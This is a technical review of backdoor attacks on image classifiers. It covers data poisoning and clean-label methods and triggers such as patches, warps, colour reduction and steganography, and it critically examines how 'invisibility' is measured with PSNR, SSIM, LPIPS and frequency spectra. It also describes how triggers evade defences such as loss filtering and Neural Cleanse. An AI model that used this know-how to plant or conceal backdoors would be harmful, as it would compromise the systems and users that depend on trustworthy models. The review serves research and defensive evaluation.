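# Invisible triggers in image backdoors: what counts as hidden in pixels, frequencies and features, and how it is measured

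## Image backdoors and the observers a trigger must escape

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Developers build one by training a neural network on a large set of labelled examples. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the network give an answer chosen in advance by an attacker whenever a picture carries a particular change, called the trigger, while it labels ordinary pictures as usual. The trigger might be a sticker, a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, a colour filter or a slight warping. Adversarial examples, the better-known attack, use a small computed disturbance to fool a normally trained network. A backdoor attacker must instead tamper with the network or its training data before anyone puts the network to use.

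Researchers have published backdoor attacks on neural networks since 2017, and many of the papers call their triggers "invisible" or "stealthy". These words can mean that the pixels barely change, that the image's frequency spectrum (its description as a sum of coarse and fine waves) looks normal, or that the activity inside the network looks normal. Whether such a claim holds depends on who is looking and what they can compare the image with.

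### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the example that most later attacks build on. They used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a standard network that reads 99.5% of them correctly. After checking that the bottom-right corner is always dark in the clean images, they copied a random share of the training set, lit up one pixel (or a small pattern of pixels) in that corner of each copy, and gave the copies a false label. A 7 with the bright pixel might be labelled 3, for example. They added these copies, called poisoned samples, to the training set and trained the network on the mixture.

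Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its average error over all the examples. Most of the sevens still have the right label, so the network has to learn what a seven looks like. The digit's shape doesn't explain why some copies are labelled 3, but the network can fit those too by learning to answer 3 when the corner pixel is bright. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that responded specifically to the trigger.

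The experiment covered all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean test images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell. On images with the trigger, the network gave the false label at least 99.91% of the time. A buyer who runs the usual acceptance test, which checks the model on held-out clean images, would therefore not detect the backdoor.

Two numbers describe a result like this. Benign accuracy is the share of clean test images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the attacker's target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write the second as

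$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}} \,\right]$$

where $f$ is the trained model, $T$ adds the trigger, $x$ is a test image and $y$ its true label. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the rate without it. With ten classes of equal size, an accurate model with no backdoor at all would then score about 10%.

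An attacker needs both numbers to be high, since a model that answers "3" to everything has a perfect ASR but is useless. Achieving both is easy. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. With clean training data, benign accuracy was 94.7%. With the BadNets patch on 0.3% of the training images, it was still 94.7%, and ASR was 100%.

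The false labels are the method's weak point. Anyone who finds a frog labelled "bird" has reason to inspect the image, however faint the trigger. Turner and colleagues showed that such images are easy to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to score a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. The poisoned images tended to get a high loss, meaning the classifier gave their labels a low probability. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, compared with an average of fewer than one in a random sample of 300.

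Attacks with false labels are called dirty-label. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images belong to the target class and are labelled correctly, so an inspector has no wrong label to notice. But the network then has little reason to learn the trigger, because it can classify an image labelled "bird" from the bird itself. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets patch to correctly labelled images, the attack failed. Even at 25% poisoning, ASR passed 50% for only one class. They then altered the images slightly before adding the patch, either with an adversarial disturbance or by using an image generator to blend them towards another class. The altered images were hard for a network to recognise, but a person would still see a bird. Many later clean-label attacks use similar optimisation, though *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a trigger from a fixed formula that needs none.

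### What the attacker controls

BadNets works through poisoned data, but Gu and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker than someone who can only contribute images: a company hired to train the network, or someone who uploads a finished model for others to download. In some runs they had to adjust the training settings to make the poisoned network converge, which someone who only contributes images could not do.

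In their survey *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) sort attack scenarios by what the victim takes from a third party. If it is a dataset, the attacker controls only the training images and labels, and the defender can still clean the data, change the training and examine the trained model. If it is a training service, the attacker also controls the training process, and the defender can test or modify the returned model but has no control over the training data. If it is a finished model, the attacker can set the weights directly, and the defender may only be able to send it images and read its outputs.

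An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data alone. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker knew neither the face-recognition network nor its training set, but added about 50 images to about 600,000 and reached an ASR above 90%. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) also limits the attacker to data, on the grounds that few people can access a victim's training process and those who can are easy to trace afterwards. Stronger access is also plausible. In the practitioner survey reported in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune third-party models, and only 24.3% said they use none.

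The attacker's access to training also affects stealth. An attacker who runs the training can add a term to the loss function that pushes the network's internal response to triggered images towards its response to clean ones. An attacker who can only supply training data has to get the same effect by choosing the right images.

### Invisible to whom

Invisibility is a relation between a trigger and an observer. Li and colleagues put this into a formula with what they call perceivable risk,

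$$R_p = \mathbb{E}\left[ D(x') \right]$$

where $x'$ is a poisoned image and $D$ is a detector, human or machine, that returns 1 for an image it flags and 0 otherwise. The formula has no value until someone chooses $D$, and a different choice can turn a risk of zero into a risk of one.

The simplest detector is a person, who can compare an image with its label and with a general sense of what such photographs look like. A filter is a program that can compare measurements of one image with the same measurements of thousands of others, and so detect patterns too faint for the eye, such as an odd peak in the frequency spectrum. The loss ranking that Turner and colleagues used is a filter. An analyst with access to the model's internals can also compare the network's activations across images. Activation clustering, for instance, checks whether the activations for images under one label fall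 into two groups.

An analyst who can inspect a model's internals may still lack the triggered images needed to compare triggered with clean activations. The most likely place to find them is the poisoned training set, which a company that downloaded a finished model does not have. Abbasi and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the defender has the model's internals or can only query it, and whether the defender has the training data.

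Whether the BadNets backdoor is hidden depends on the observer. Testing the model only on clean images does not reveal it. A person who opens the training folder can see the patch and the wrong label on a poisoned image. A loss filter ranks poisoned images as suspect more often than the rest. When Gu and colleagues repeated their attack on photographs of road signs, using a trigger the size of a Post-it note, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

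### With and without the original

Observers also differ in whether they have the clean original. In a paired comparison they have it next to the triggered version, while in an unpaired inspection they have only the suspect picture, perhaps with other clean pictures of the same kind for reference.

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) showed people images from 20 attacks, half of them backdoors, both with and without the original for comparison. They point out that a triggered image must look unchanged beside its original but only has to look like a normal picture on its own. One trigger, an Instagram colour filter, alters 99% of the pixels. Participants noticed it 98.6% of the time when they could see the original and between 33% and 39% of the time when they couldn't. Some of the detections without the original were probably luck, since participants also flagged 24% of clean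 images when they had no reference pictures, compared with 12% when they had them.

Most published stealth scores are paired, meaning that they compare a triggered image with its original. Standard pixel metrics such as PSNR and SSIM measure how close two images are, so nobody can compute them without the original. Researchers often make this comparison explicit when they claim stealth. Yin and colleagues, for example, describe stealth in pixel space as similarity to "the corresponding benign samples". Attackers and researchers running benchmarks have those samples. Liu and colleagues identify one real inspector who also has them, the owner of a dataset who suspects that someone has tampered with it. A team that gathered its images from the web has no original to compare with a suspect image.

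A good paired score is still decent evidence that human viewers will miss a trigger in the picture, though they may notice a wrong label. People who cannot tell two pictures apart side by side are unlikely to do better when they see only one. A bad paired score is much weaker evidence that people will notice the trigger, as the Instagram filter shows. Even an excellent score does not show that a trigger will escape a detection filter or an analyst, because a change of one or two brightness levels per pixel can form a regular pattern that stands out over thousands of images, or set off a large response inside the network.

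### The training image and the test image

An attacker uses the trigger once to poison the training set and once to activate the backdoor, and the two versions need not be equally visible. Chen and colleagues, who were the first to ask that a trigger be hard for people to notice, mixed a picture of glasses $k$ into a face $x$ at a strength $\alpha$, so that each pixel under the glasses became $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2 in the training images, which made the glasses hard to make out, and to 1 at test time, the equivalent of putting the glasses on. With 57 poisoned images, ASR passed 90%.

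Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training images altogether. They took a picture $t$ from the target class, and a picture from another class with a visible patch pasted on, $\tilde{s}$. Then they searched for a poisoned image $z$ that solves

$$\min_z \; \lVert f(z) - f(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - t \rVert_\infty < \epsilon$$

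where $f$ gives the features that a pretrained network computes. The constraint, with $\epsilon$ at 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, keeps every pixel of $z$ close to $t$, so $z$ looks like the target class and its label is correct. The objective makes $z$ resemble the patched picture inside the network. A victim who fine-tunes the pretrained network on such images ends up with a model that links the patch to the target class, although the patch appeared in none of them. At test time the attacker pastes on a plainly visible square that covers less than 2% of the picture, and accuracy falls from 98% to 40%.

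*Sleeper Agent* (2021) extends this kind of attack to networks trained from scratch. It reserves the term "hidden trigger" for this kind of attack and uses "invisible" for attacks that disguise a trigger by warping the image or by steganography. The distinction is useful because a hidden trigger in this sense can be as conspicuous as a sticker when the attacker uses it.

How much a more visible trigger at test time matters depends on the setting. A person screening training data sees the training version, while the test version may only have to pass an unattended camera. Turner and colleagues allow for this by training with a faint patch and also testing with a full-strength one. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack, Tajalli and colleagues measured a mean squared pixel error on CIFAR-10 that was more than eight times as large at test time as in training. A stealth score for such an attack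 therefore means little unless researchers state whether they measured the training or the test image.

### The ideal and the footprint

A perfectly stealthy backdoor would leave a system that no inspection could distinguish from a clean one. Tajalli and colleagues call this ideal latent stealthiness and point out that nobody can observe it, because no finite list of metrics, visual checks and defences covers every possible inspection. Researchers can measure a footprint, which is a difference between clean and backdoored behaviour in one stated space, such as the pixels or the network's features.

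For other kinds of attack, cryptography can be used to prove that a backdoor is undetectable instead of measuring how well it is hidden. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) define undetectability by whether the detector receives only answers to queries or the full weights and training data. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that certain models can contain backdoors that are undetectable in each case. Their proofs assume that the attacker trains the model. They suggest that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable with access to the weights and training data.

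In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attacks in which the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned samples. Kaneko proves that a defender with the full model and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can reconstruct this rule by running the attacker's training procedure on those examples. The result does not help a defender who has not yet found any triggered images.

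For triggers planted through training data, the evidence consists of the traces they leave, and faint traces may simply mean that the network never learned the backdoor. In one run by Tajalli and colleagues, triggered images were barely distinguishable from clean ones in the network's features, and the attack success rate was under 5%.

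## Small changes to pixels: norms, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

The most common claim of invisibility is that the image with the trigger has nearly the same pixels as the original. To check this, researchers subtract one image from the other and reduce the difference to a single number. There are many ways to do this, and a trigger that is tiny by one measure can be large by another.

### Norms, MSE and PSNR

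A 32×32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at 1,024 positions. Each number is a brightness level from 0 to 255, though many papers divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ the triggered image, the difference $\delta = x' - x$ is a list of the same length. A norm measures the size of such a list. Papers on triggers use four:

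$$\lVert\delta\rVert_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The $\ell_0$ norm is the number of values that changed, regardless of how much each changed. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, regardless of how many values changed by that amount. The 16-level limit in the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues was an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The $\ell_2$ norm squares the changes before adding them, so one change of 10 levels counts as much as a hundred changes of 1 level.

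Mean squared error (MSE) is the $\ell_2$ norm squared and divided by the number of values $n$. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts MSE on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. Every extra 10 dB divides MSE by ten. The typical change (the square root of MSE) is about 25 levels at 20 dB, about 8 at 30 dB, and between 2 and 3 at 40 dB. Reporting PSNR alongside MSE adds no information, because PSNR is calculated from MSE.

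Suppose an attacker shifts every value in a 32×32 image by 8 levels, some up and some down. A second attacker changes only a 3×3 patch in one corner, shifting all 27 values there by 85 levels, a third of the full range.

| Measure | 8 levels everywhere | 85 levels in a 3×3 patch |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ (values changed) | 3,072 | 27 |
| $\ell_1$ | 24,576 | 2,295 |
| $\ell_2$ | 443 | 442 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 8 | 85 |
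| MSE | 64 | 63.5 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |

The patch is a small, obvious mark, while the other change is faint but covers the whole picture. The patch is much smaller than the other change by $\ell_0$ and much larger by $\ell_\infty$, and the two are equal by PSNR. All three comparisons are correct, but someone has to decide which kind of change matters more before any of these numbers can count as a measure of stealth.

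All of these measures also treat the image as an unordered list of values. Adding 8 levels to every value makes the picture slightly brighter. Adding or subtracting 8 at random makes it grainy. Raising the left half by 8 and lowering the right half by 8 creates a faint vertical edge in the middle. The three pictures look different, but every measure in the table gives them the same score.

PSNR has another weakness when the trigger is a patch. MSE averages over the whole image, so a patch of fixed size scores better on a larger image. Tajalli and colleagues measured this with DFBA, an attack that edits a finished model's weights and uses a small patch as its trigger. PSNR rose from 25.3 dB on the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10 to 31.3 dB on 64×64 images and 33.1 dB on 80×80 images. The $\ell_2$ size of the change stayed at about 3 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the patch had not become any fainter.

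### SSIM and LPIPS

SSIM, the structural similarity index, takes the arrangement of the pixels into account. Software usually computes it in a small window that slides over both images, and then averages the results. For the contents $x$ and $y$ of one window,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

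where $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance (a measure of contrast) and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, which is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical windows score 1.

The 8-level change shows how SSIM differs from PSNR. In a window with a mean brightness of 128, adding 8 to every value leaves the contrast and pattern unchanged, and SSIM is 0.998. Random changes of plus or minus 8 add variance unrelated to the original. SSIM is still 0.98 in a highly textured window, where brightness has a standard deviation of 40, but it drops to 0.51 in a nearly flat window with a standard deviation of 2, such as a patch of clear sky. PSNR is 30.1 dB in all three cases. SSIM matches what people see better here, since grain is much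 easier to see against the sky than in grass.

SSIM can also be misleading. A uniform change in brightness barely affects it. It compares windows position by position, so moving a finely textured area by a pixel can lower the score a lot, although nobody would notice. A small patch lowers the score only in the windows it overlaps, and averaging over all windows hides most of that drop. Tajalli and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.956 for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, even though its largest change is about 80% of the full brightness range.

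LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images through the activations of a fixed network that its developers have already trained to recognise pictures:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat\phi^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat\phi^{\,l}_{hw}(x')\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat\phi^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the list of activations at position $(h,w)$ in layer $l$, scaled to unit length, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The channel weights $w_l$ were fitted to people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Identical images score 0.

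LPIPS values depend on the network used to compute them and seem to depend heavily on image size. Tajalli and colleagues computed LPIPS with AlexNet, an early image classifier. They tested Blend, which faintly mixes a fixed picture into every image, as Chen and colleagues did with the glasses. PSNR was similar on CIFAR-10 (21.0 dB) and Imagenette (20.0 dB), a set of ten ImageNet classes that they reduced to 80×80 pixels, but LPIPS rose from 0.048 to 0.203. For WaNet, a warping attack, PSNR was better on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, but LPIPS was three times worse. The two datasets differ in content as well as size, but an LPIPS of 0.05 clearly does not mean the same thing on both.

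LPIPS also uses a network separate from the backdoored model. That network was not trained on the trigger, so there is no reason to expect it to respond to the trigger, whereas the attacker trained the victim's network to respond strongly. A good LPIPS score is therefore evidence about how an image looks, but it doesn't measure how the victim's network represents the image.

### Warping, colour reduction and steganography

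Nguyen and Tran (2021) use a slight warp as the trigger in *WaNet*. They argue that people easily spot something that does not belong in a picture, such as a patch or a stripe, but are bad at recognising small geometric distortions. Their program lays a 4×4 grid over the image, draws a random shift for each grid point and rescales the shifts to an average size of 0.5. It interpolates between the grid points to get a smooth shift for every pixel and trims any shift that reaches outside the picture. Each pixel of the new image takes its colour from the shifted position in the old one. The attacker generates this warping field once and applies it to every image.

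The effect on pixel scores follows from the fact that warping only moves what is already there. For a small shift $M(p)$ at position $p$, the change in brightness is roughly

$$x'(p) - x(p) \approx \nabla x(p) \cdot M(p)$$

where $\nabla x(p)$ is the rate at which brightness changes around $p$. In a smooth area this rate is close to zero and the pixel hardly changes. Along a sharp edge it can change a lot. In the measurements by Tajalli and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the typical change is about 7 levels and the largest about 44. These larger changes lie on edges that the picture already had, where the eye has little reason to be suspicious, although participants in Nguyen and Tran's own trial did catch some of the warped road signs.

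Training a network to respond to the warp itself was harder. With ordinary poisoning, the network reached a high ASR by learning pixel-level artefacts left by the warping. Neural Cleanse, a defence that computes the smallest pattern able to push any image into a given class, then exposed the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran solved this by also training on images with other, random warps and correct labels. They call this noise mode. In their default setting, 10% of the training images carry the trigger and 20% carry a random warp. ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.55%. When they photographed 50 warped images on a screen with a phone, 96% still activated the backdoor.

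Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduce the number of colour levels instead. They reason that human vision is insensitive to small changes in colour depth. For an image with 8 bits per channel, their trigger replaces each value $x$ with

$$T(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{255}\,(2^d - 1)\right)}{2^d - 1} \cdot 255$$

The default is $d = 5$, which leaves 32 levels about 8.2 apart on the 0–255 scale. A value of 100, for example, becomes 98.7. Rounding alone changes a value by at most about 4, which is why PSNR is so high.

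With few colour levels, a smooth gradient breaks up into visible bands. Wang and colleagues therefore add Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed, so that the average colour of a small area stays about right. The same rule produces a different pattern of changes in each image, which defeats defences that assume one fixed pattern.

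Such a small change is hard for a network to learn. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary training had difficulty converging, so they also train on adversarial examples aimed at the target class. This teaches the network to ignore adversarial disturbances and rely on the colour reduction. The attacker must therefore control the training process, as with WaNet's noise mode. In the benchmark by Tajalli and colleagues, BppAttack had an ASR of 69.5% with 2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, while the crude BadNets patch had 100% with 0.3% poisoned.

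Colour reduction also leaves traces that a paired score doesn't measure. One colour channel of an ordinary photograph can use any of 256 levels, but after the default rounding it uses at most 32. A program could count these levels without the original. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest checking colour depth as a possible defence.

ISSBA uses a neural network to generate its triggers. Yin and colleagues describe it as an encoder and decoder originally meant for steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking file. The encoder writes a message into an image while changing the image as little as possible, and the decoder is trained to recover the message. The encoder adapts its changes to each image, so the trigger differs slightly from one image to the next.

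The quality of an ISSBA trigger depends on how well its encoder and decoder were trained. Yin and colleagues measured a PSNR of 39.2 dB on MNIST, 23.5 dB on CIFAR-10 and 19.0 dB on GTSRB, a set of German road signs. Wang and colleagues found an unnatural "black fog" in their ISSBA example. The training is also slow. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Wang and colleagues needed seven and a half hours to train the encoder and decoder, compared with 78 extra minutes for BppAttack. Both attacks had an ASR above 99%.

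### Scores on CIFAR-10

Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks with the same code, which removes many of the differences between papers. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. The norms are on the 0-to-1 scale, and the typical change, calculated from their MSE values, is in levels out of 255.

| Trigger | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | Typical change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 13.2 | 2.84 | 13 | 25.8 dB |
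| Blend (faint overlay) | 230 | 4.92 | 23 | 21.0 dB |
| WaNet (warp) | 46.5 | 1.42 | 7 | 31.5 dB |
| BppAttack (fewer colours) | 24.6 | 0.525 | 2 | 40.5 dB |
| Narcissus, training images | 188 | 3.43 | 16 | 24.2 dB |
| Narcissus, test images | 542 | 9.98 | 46 | 14.9 dB |

By PSNR, BppAttack and WaNet change the image least. The two older triggers, BadNets and Blend, were not designed for high PSNR and change it more. BadNets has the lowest $\ell_1$ of all, about half that of BppAttack, because its patch leaves nearly the whole image unchanged. But it also has the highest $\ell_\infty$, 0.811, compared with 0.191 for Blend.

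LPIPS and SSIM do not reliably show whether people can see a trigger. On CIFAR-10, BadNets and WaNet have almost the same LPIPS, 0.0044 and 0.0043, and their SSIM values are 0.956 and 0.978. Yet the BadNets trigger is a patch that anyone can see by opening the file, while the WaNet trigger is a warp that most people would miss. A paper that reported only LPIPS could present the two as equally stealthy.

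For Narcissus, the gap between training and test images comes from the strength of the trigger, a pattern that the attacker optimises in advance. The trigger changes each pixel value by at most 16 levels in training images and at most 48 at test time. Tripling a change multiplies MSE by nine, which lowers PSNR by 9.5 dB, close to the measured drop of 9.3 dB. SSIM falls from 0.818 to 0.532.

Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, designed to leave fewer traces in the model's features, also use weaker triggers for training than for testing. PSNR falls from 28.7 dB in training to 18.2 dB in testing for Adap-Patch, and from 26.4 to 20.9 dB for Adap-Blend.

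### A hundredfold disagreement over BppAttack

Papers report very different PSNR values for BppAttack on CIFAR-10, although the same trigger on the same dataset should get similar scores. Tajalli and colleagues report 40.5 dB, and Yin and colleagues report 20.06 dB. The 20.4 dB gap means MSE is about 110 times as large in the second paper as in the first. The typical pixel change is between 2 and 3 levels in the first paper and about 25 in the second.

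The difference probably lies in the trigger itself. A general error in how one team computes PSNR is unlikely, because the two papers report 31.5 and 29.95 dB for WaNet, which is close enough for a trigger with a random component. Their SSIM values for WaNet are much further apart, at 0.978 and 0.773, but SSIM has more settings that can vary, such as the window size and the treatment of colour.

The most obvious candidate is the number of colour levels. Rounding to levels that are $\Delta$ apart gives errors spread roughly evenly between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, and the mean square of such errors is $\Delta^2/12$. With $d$ bits, $\Delta = 255/(2^d-1)$, and the expected scores are:

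| Bits per channel | Levels | Spacing | Expected PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 8.2 | 40.6 dB |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 34.3 dB |
| 3 | 8 | 36.4 | 27.7 dB |
| 2 | 4 | 85 | 20.3 dB |

Dithering lowers each figure by about 1 dB, because each pixel then carries part of its neighbours' errors as well as its own. Tajalli and colleagues report a score that fits plain rounding to 32 levels, the original attack's default. Yin and colleagues report a score that is far too low for 32 levels, with or without dithering, but fits rounding to about four. They do not state which setting they used, so this is a guess.

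A coarser palette would make sense in Yin and colleagues' experiment, because they assume an attacker who can only supply data. A 32-level trigger may be too faint for the model to learn under that restriction. Wang and colleagues could plant a faint trigger because they controlled the training. Yin and colleagues report an ASR of 91.3% for BppAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.9% in the original paper.

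The MNIST results also suggest that the implementations differ. Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 99.79% for BppAttack on MNIST, but Yin and colleagues leave the attack out of their MNIST results. They say it often produces values outside the valid range, and that clipping those values removes the trigger. The published rounding formula cannot produce such values, since it maps 0 to 0, 255 to 255 and everything else to a level in between. They could come from dithering, because an error passed on from a neighbouring pixel may push a pixel past the limit.

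The discrepancy changes which attack looks stealthier. Yin and colleagues measured their own 3S-Attack at 35.65 dB on CIFAR-10, which is far better than the 20.06 dB figure for BppAttack but clearly worse than the 40.5 dB figure. Their comparison may be fair for an attacker who can only poison data, if such an attacker really needs a coarser palette. It does not show that the 3S-Attack changes pixels less than BppAttack in its original form.

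### How small is small enough

No agreed score separates visible from invisible triggers. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, set their PSNR threshold at 30 dB and also tested values from 26 to 34 dB, because most of the earlier invisible attacks they cite fall in that range. The threshold is based on convention in attack papers, not on measurements of human vision. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, describe their test-time triggers as having "low distortion" at an average PSNR of 24.76 dB, which is below the *IU* threshold, with a largest change of about 27 levels.

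The Lilith triggers fail the standard in *IU* because their MSE is more than three times the limit. Their PSNR is also about 1 dB below that of the BadNets patch in the measurements by Tajalli and colleagues. They are not necessarily easier to see than the patch, because a faint change spread over the whole image can have a higher MSE than a small bright square. But a PSNR of 24.76 dB cannot by itself support a claim of stealth when a plainly visible trigger scores higher.

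LPIPS gives the opposite order, with an average of 0.0335 for Lilith and a best value of 0.1913, at 34 dB, for IU. IU works on 224×224 images and Lilith's default dataset is CIFAR-10, so much of this difference may come from image size alone. Image size also complicates Nguyen and Tran's figures, because they computed the PSNR and LPIPS of their example warps at 224×224, although the CIFAR-10 and road-sign images in their experiments were 32×32.

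IU is useful for studying thresholds because its attackers optimise against one directly. The aim is a separate trigger for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, so that the attacker can choose any wrong answer at test time. A network generates the triggers, and its training combines two losses. One is low when a clean, pretrained classifier assigns the triggered image to the intended class. The other is

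$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} = \max\left(0,\; p - \mathrm{PSNR}(x', x)\right)$$

where $p$ is the chosen threshold. This loss is zero once PSNR reaches $p$, so the generator gains nothing by making the trigger any fainter, and the results mostly land just above the limit. Lin and colleagues compared them with Univ, an earlier attack with the same aim and a visible, blended trigger:

| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
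|---|---|---|---|
| Univ | 19.3 dB | 0.824 | 0.297 |
| IU, $p = 26$ | 26.4 dB | 0.694 | 0.414 |
| IU, $p = 28$ | 28.7 dB | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| IU, $p = 30$ | 30.0 dB | 0.895 | 0.280 |
| IU, $p = 32$ | 32.4 dB | 0.897 | 0.235 |
| IU, $p = 34$ | 34.1 dB | 0.906 | 0.191 |

At 26 and 28 dB, IU is far better than the visible trigger by PSNR but worse by SSIM and LPIPS. A possible reason, based on the SSIM formula, is that IU's triggers are noise patterns, and noise lowers SSIM a lot wherever the original image is smooth. The generator met its limit on PSNR, the only one of the three measures in its loss, while the image got worse by the other two. IU is better than the visible trigger by all three measures only from 30 dB upwards.

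Raising PSNR also weakens the attack. Lin and colleagues found that ASR was still high at 28 dB but fell at 32 and 34 dB. An attacker can make up for a fainter trigger by poisoning more images. In their main comparison, ASR was 72.0% with two poisoned images per class, 85.8% with five and 93.8% with eight. But IU is a dirty-label attack, so each extra image gives someone another chance to notice a wrong label.

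How faint a trigger can be and still work depends on the attack. Wang and colleagues still had a high ASR at 6 bits per channel, a PSNR of roughly 47 dB, and it dropped only at 7 bits. Their trigger follows one simple rule and they controlled the training, whereas in IU the network has to learn 1,000 different triggers from poisoned data alone.

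## A normal-looking frequency spectrum

Changing every pixel value by 8 levels gives the same PSNR whether it brightens the picture, adds random grain or draws a faint edge, but the three changes have very different frequency spectra. A detector that examines frequencies can therefore find triggers that are tiny by pixel measures. Since 2021, researchers have designed several triggers to pass frequency checks too, and they disagree about what passing means.

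### An image as a sum of waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns. Each pattern is one cosine wave running down the image multiplied by another running across it. For one colour channel $x$ with height $H$ and width $W$, the weight of pattern $(u,v)$ is

$$X(u,v) = N_u N_v \sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\sum_{j=0}^{W-1} x(i,j)\,\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{2H}\,\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{2W}$$

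where $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of half-waves that fit into the height and the width. The factor $N_u$ is $\sqrt{1/H}$ when $u = 0$ and $\sqrt{2/H}$ otherwise, and $N_v$ follows the same rule with $W$. The usual name for these weights is coefficients. A 32×32 channel has 1,024 pixel values and 1,024 coefficients, and the reverse transform recovers the pixels exactly, so the two descriptions hold the same information.

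Coefficient $(0,0)$ corresponds to a flat pattern and measures the average brightness. Small values of $u$ and $v$ correspond to broad shading, and large values to fine detail. The pattern for $(31,31)$ alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next.

In one 32×32 channel, the brighter picture differs from the original in a single coefficient, $(0,0)$, which rises by 256. About the faint edge, 81% of its energy (the sum of its squared coefficients) is in $(0,1)$, the broadest wave across the picture. The grain changes all 1,024 coefficients, typically by about 8.

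Neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar colours, and sharp edges are rare, so most of the energy is at low frequencies. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites older studies which found that the average spectrum of natural images falls roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the frequency and $\alpha$ is about 2. Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the energy to about a quarter. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with a slope of about −2. *LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) fitted such lines to 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and found an average slope of −1.89. The standard deviation across images was 0.38, so a photograph with a slope of −1.5 is not unusual.

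The word "spectral" does not always refer to image frequencies in this field. The defence Spectral Signatures, for instance, analyses a network's internal features.

### The total change stays the same

A trigger that is "invisible in both pixel space and frequency space" sounds like two achievements. As far as the total size of the change goes, there is only one. If $D$ is the DCT and $\delta = x' - x$ is the change to the pixels, then

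$$\lVert D(x') - D(x)\rVert_2 = \lVert D(\delta)\rVert_2 = \lVert \delta\rVert_2$$

The first step holds because the DCT is linear, so subtracting two transformed images gives the same result as transforming their difference. The second holds because the factors $N_u$ and $N_v$ make the DCT orthonormal, so it rotates the list of numbers without stretching it. The Fourier transform and many wavelet transforms have the same property with suitable scaling.

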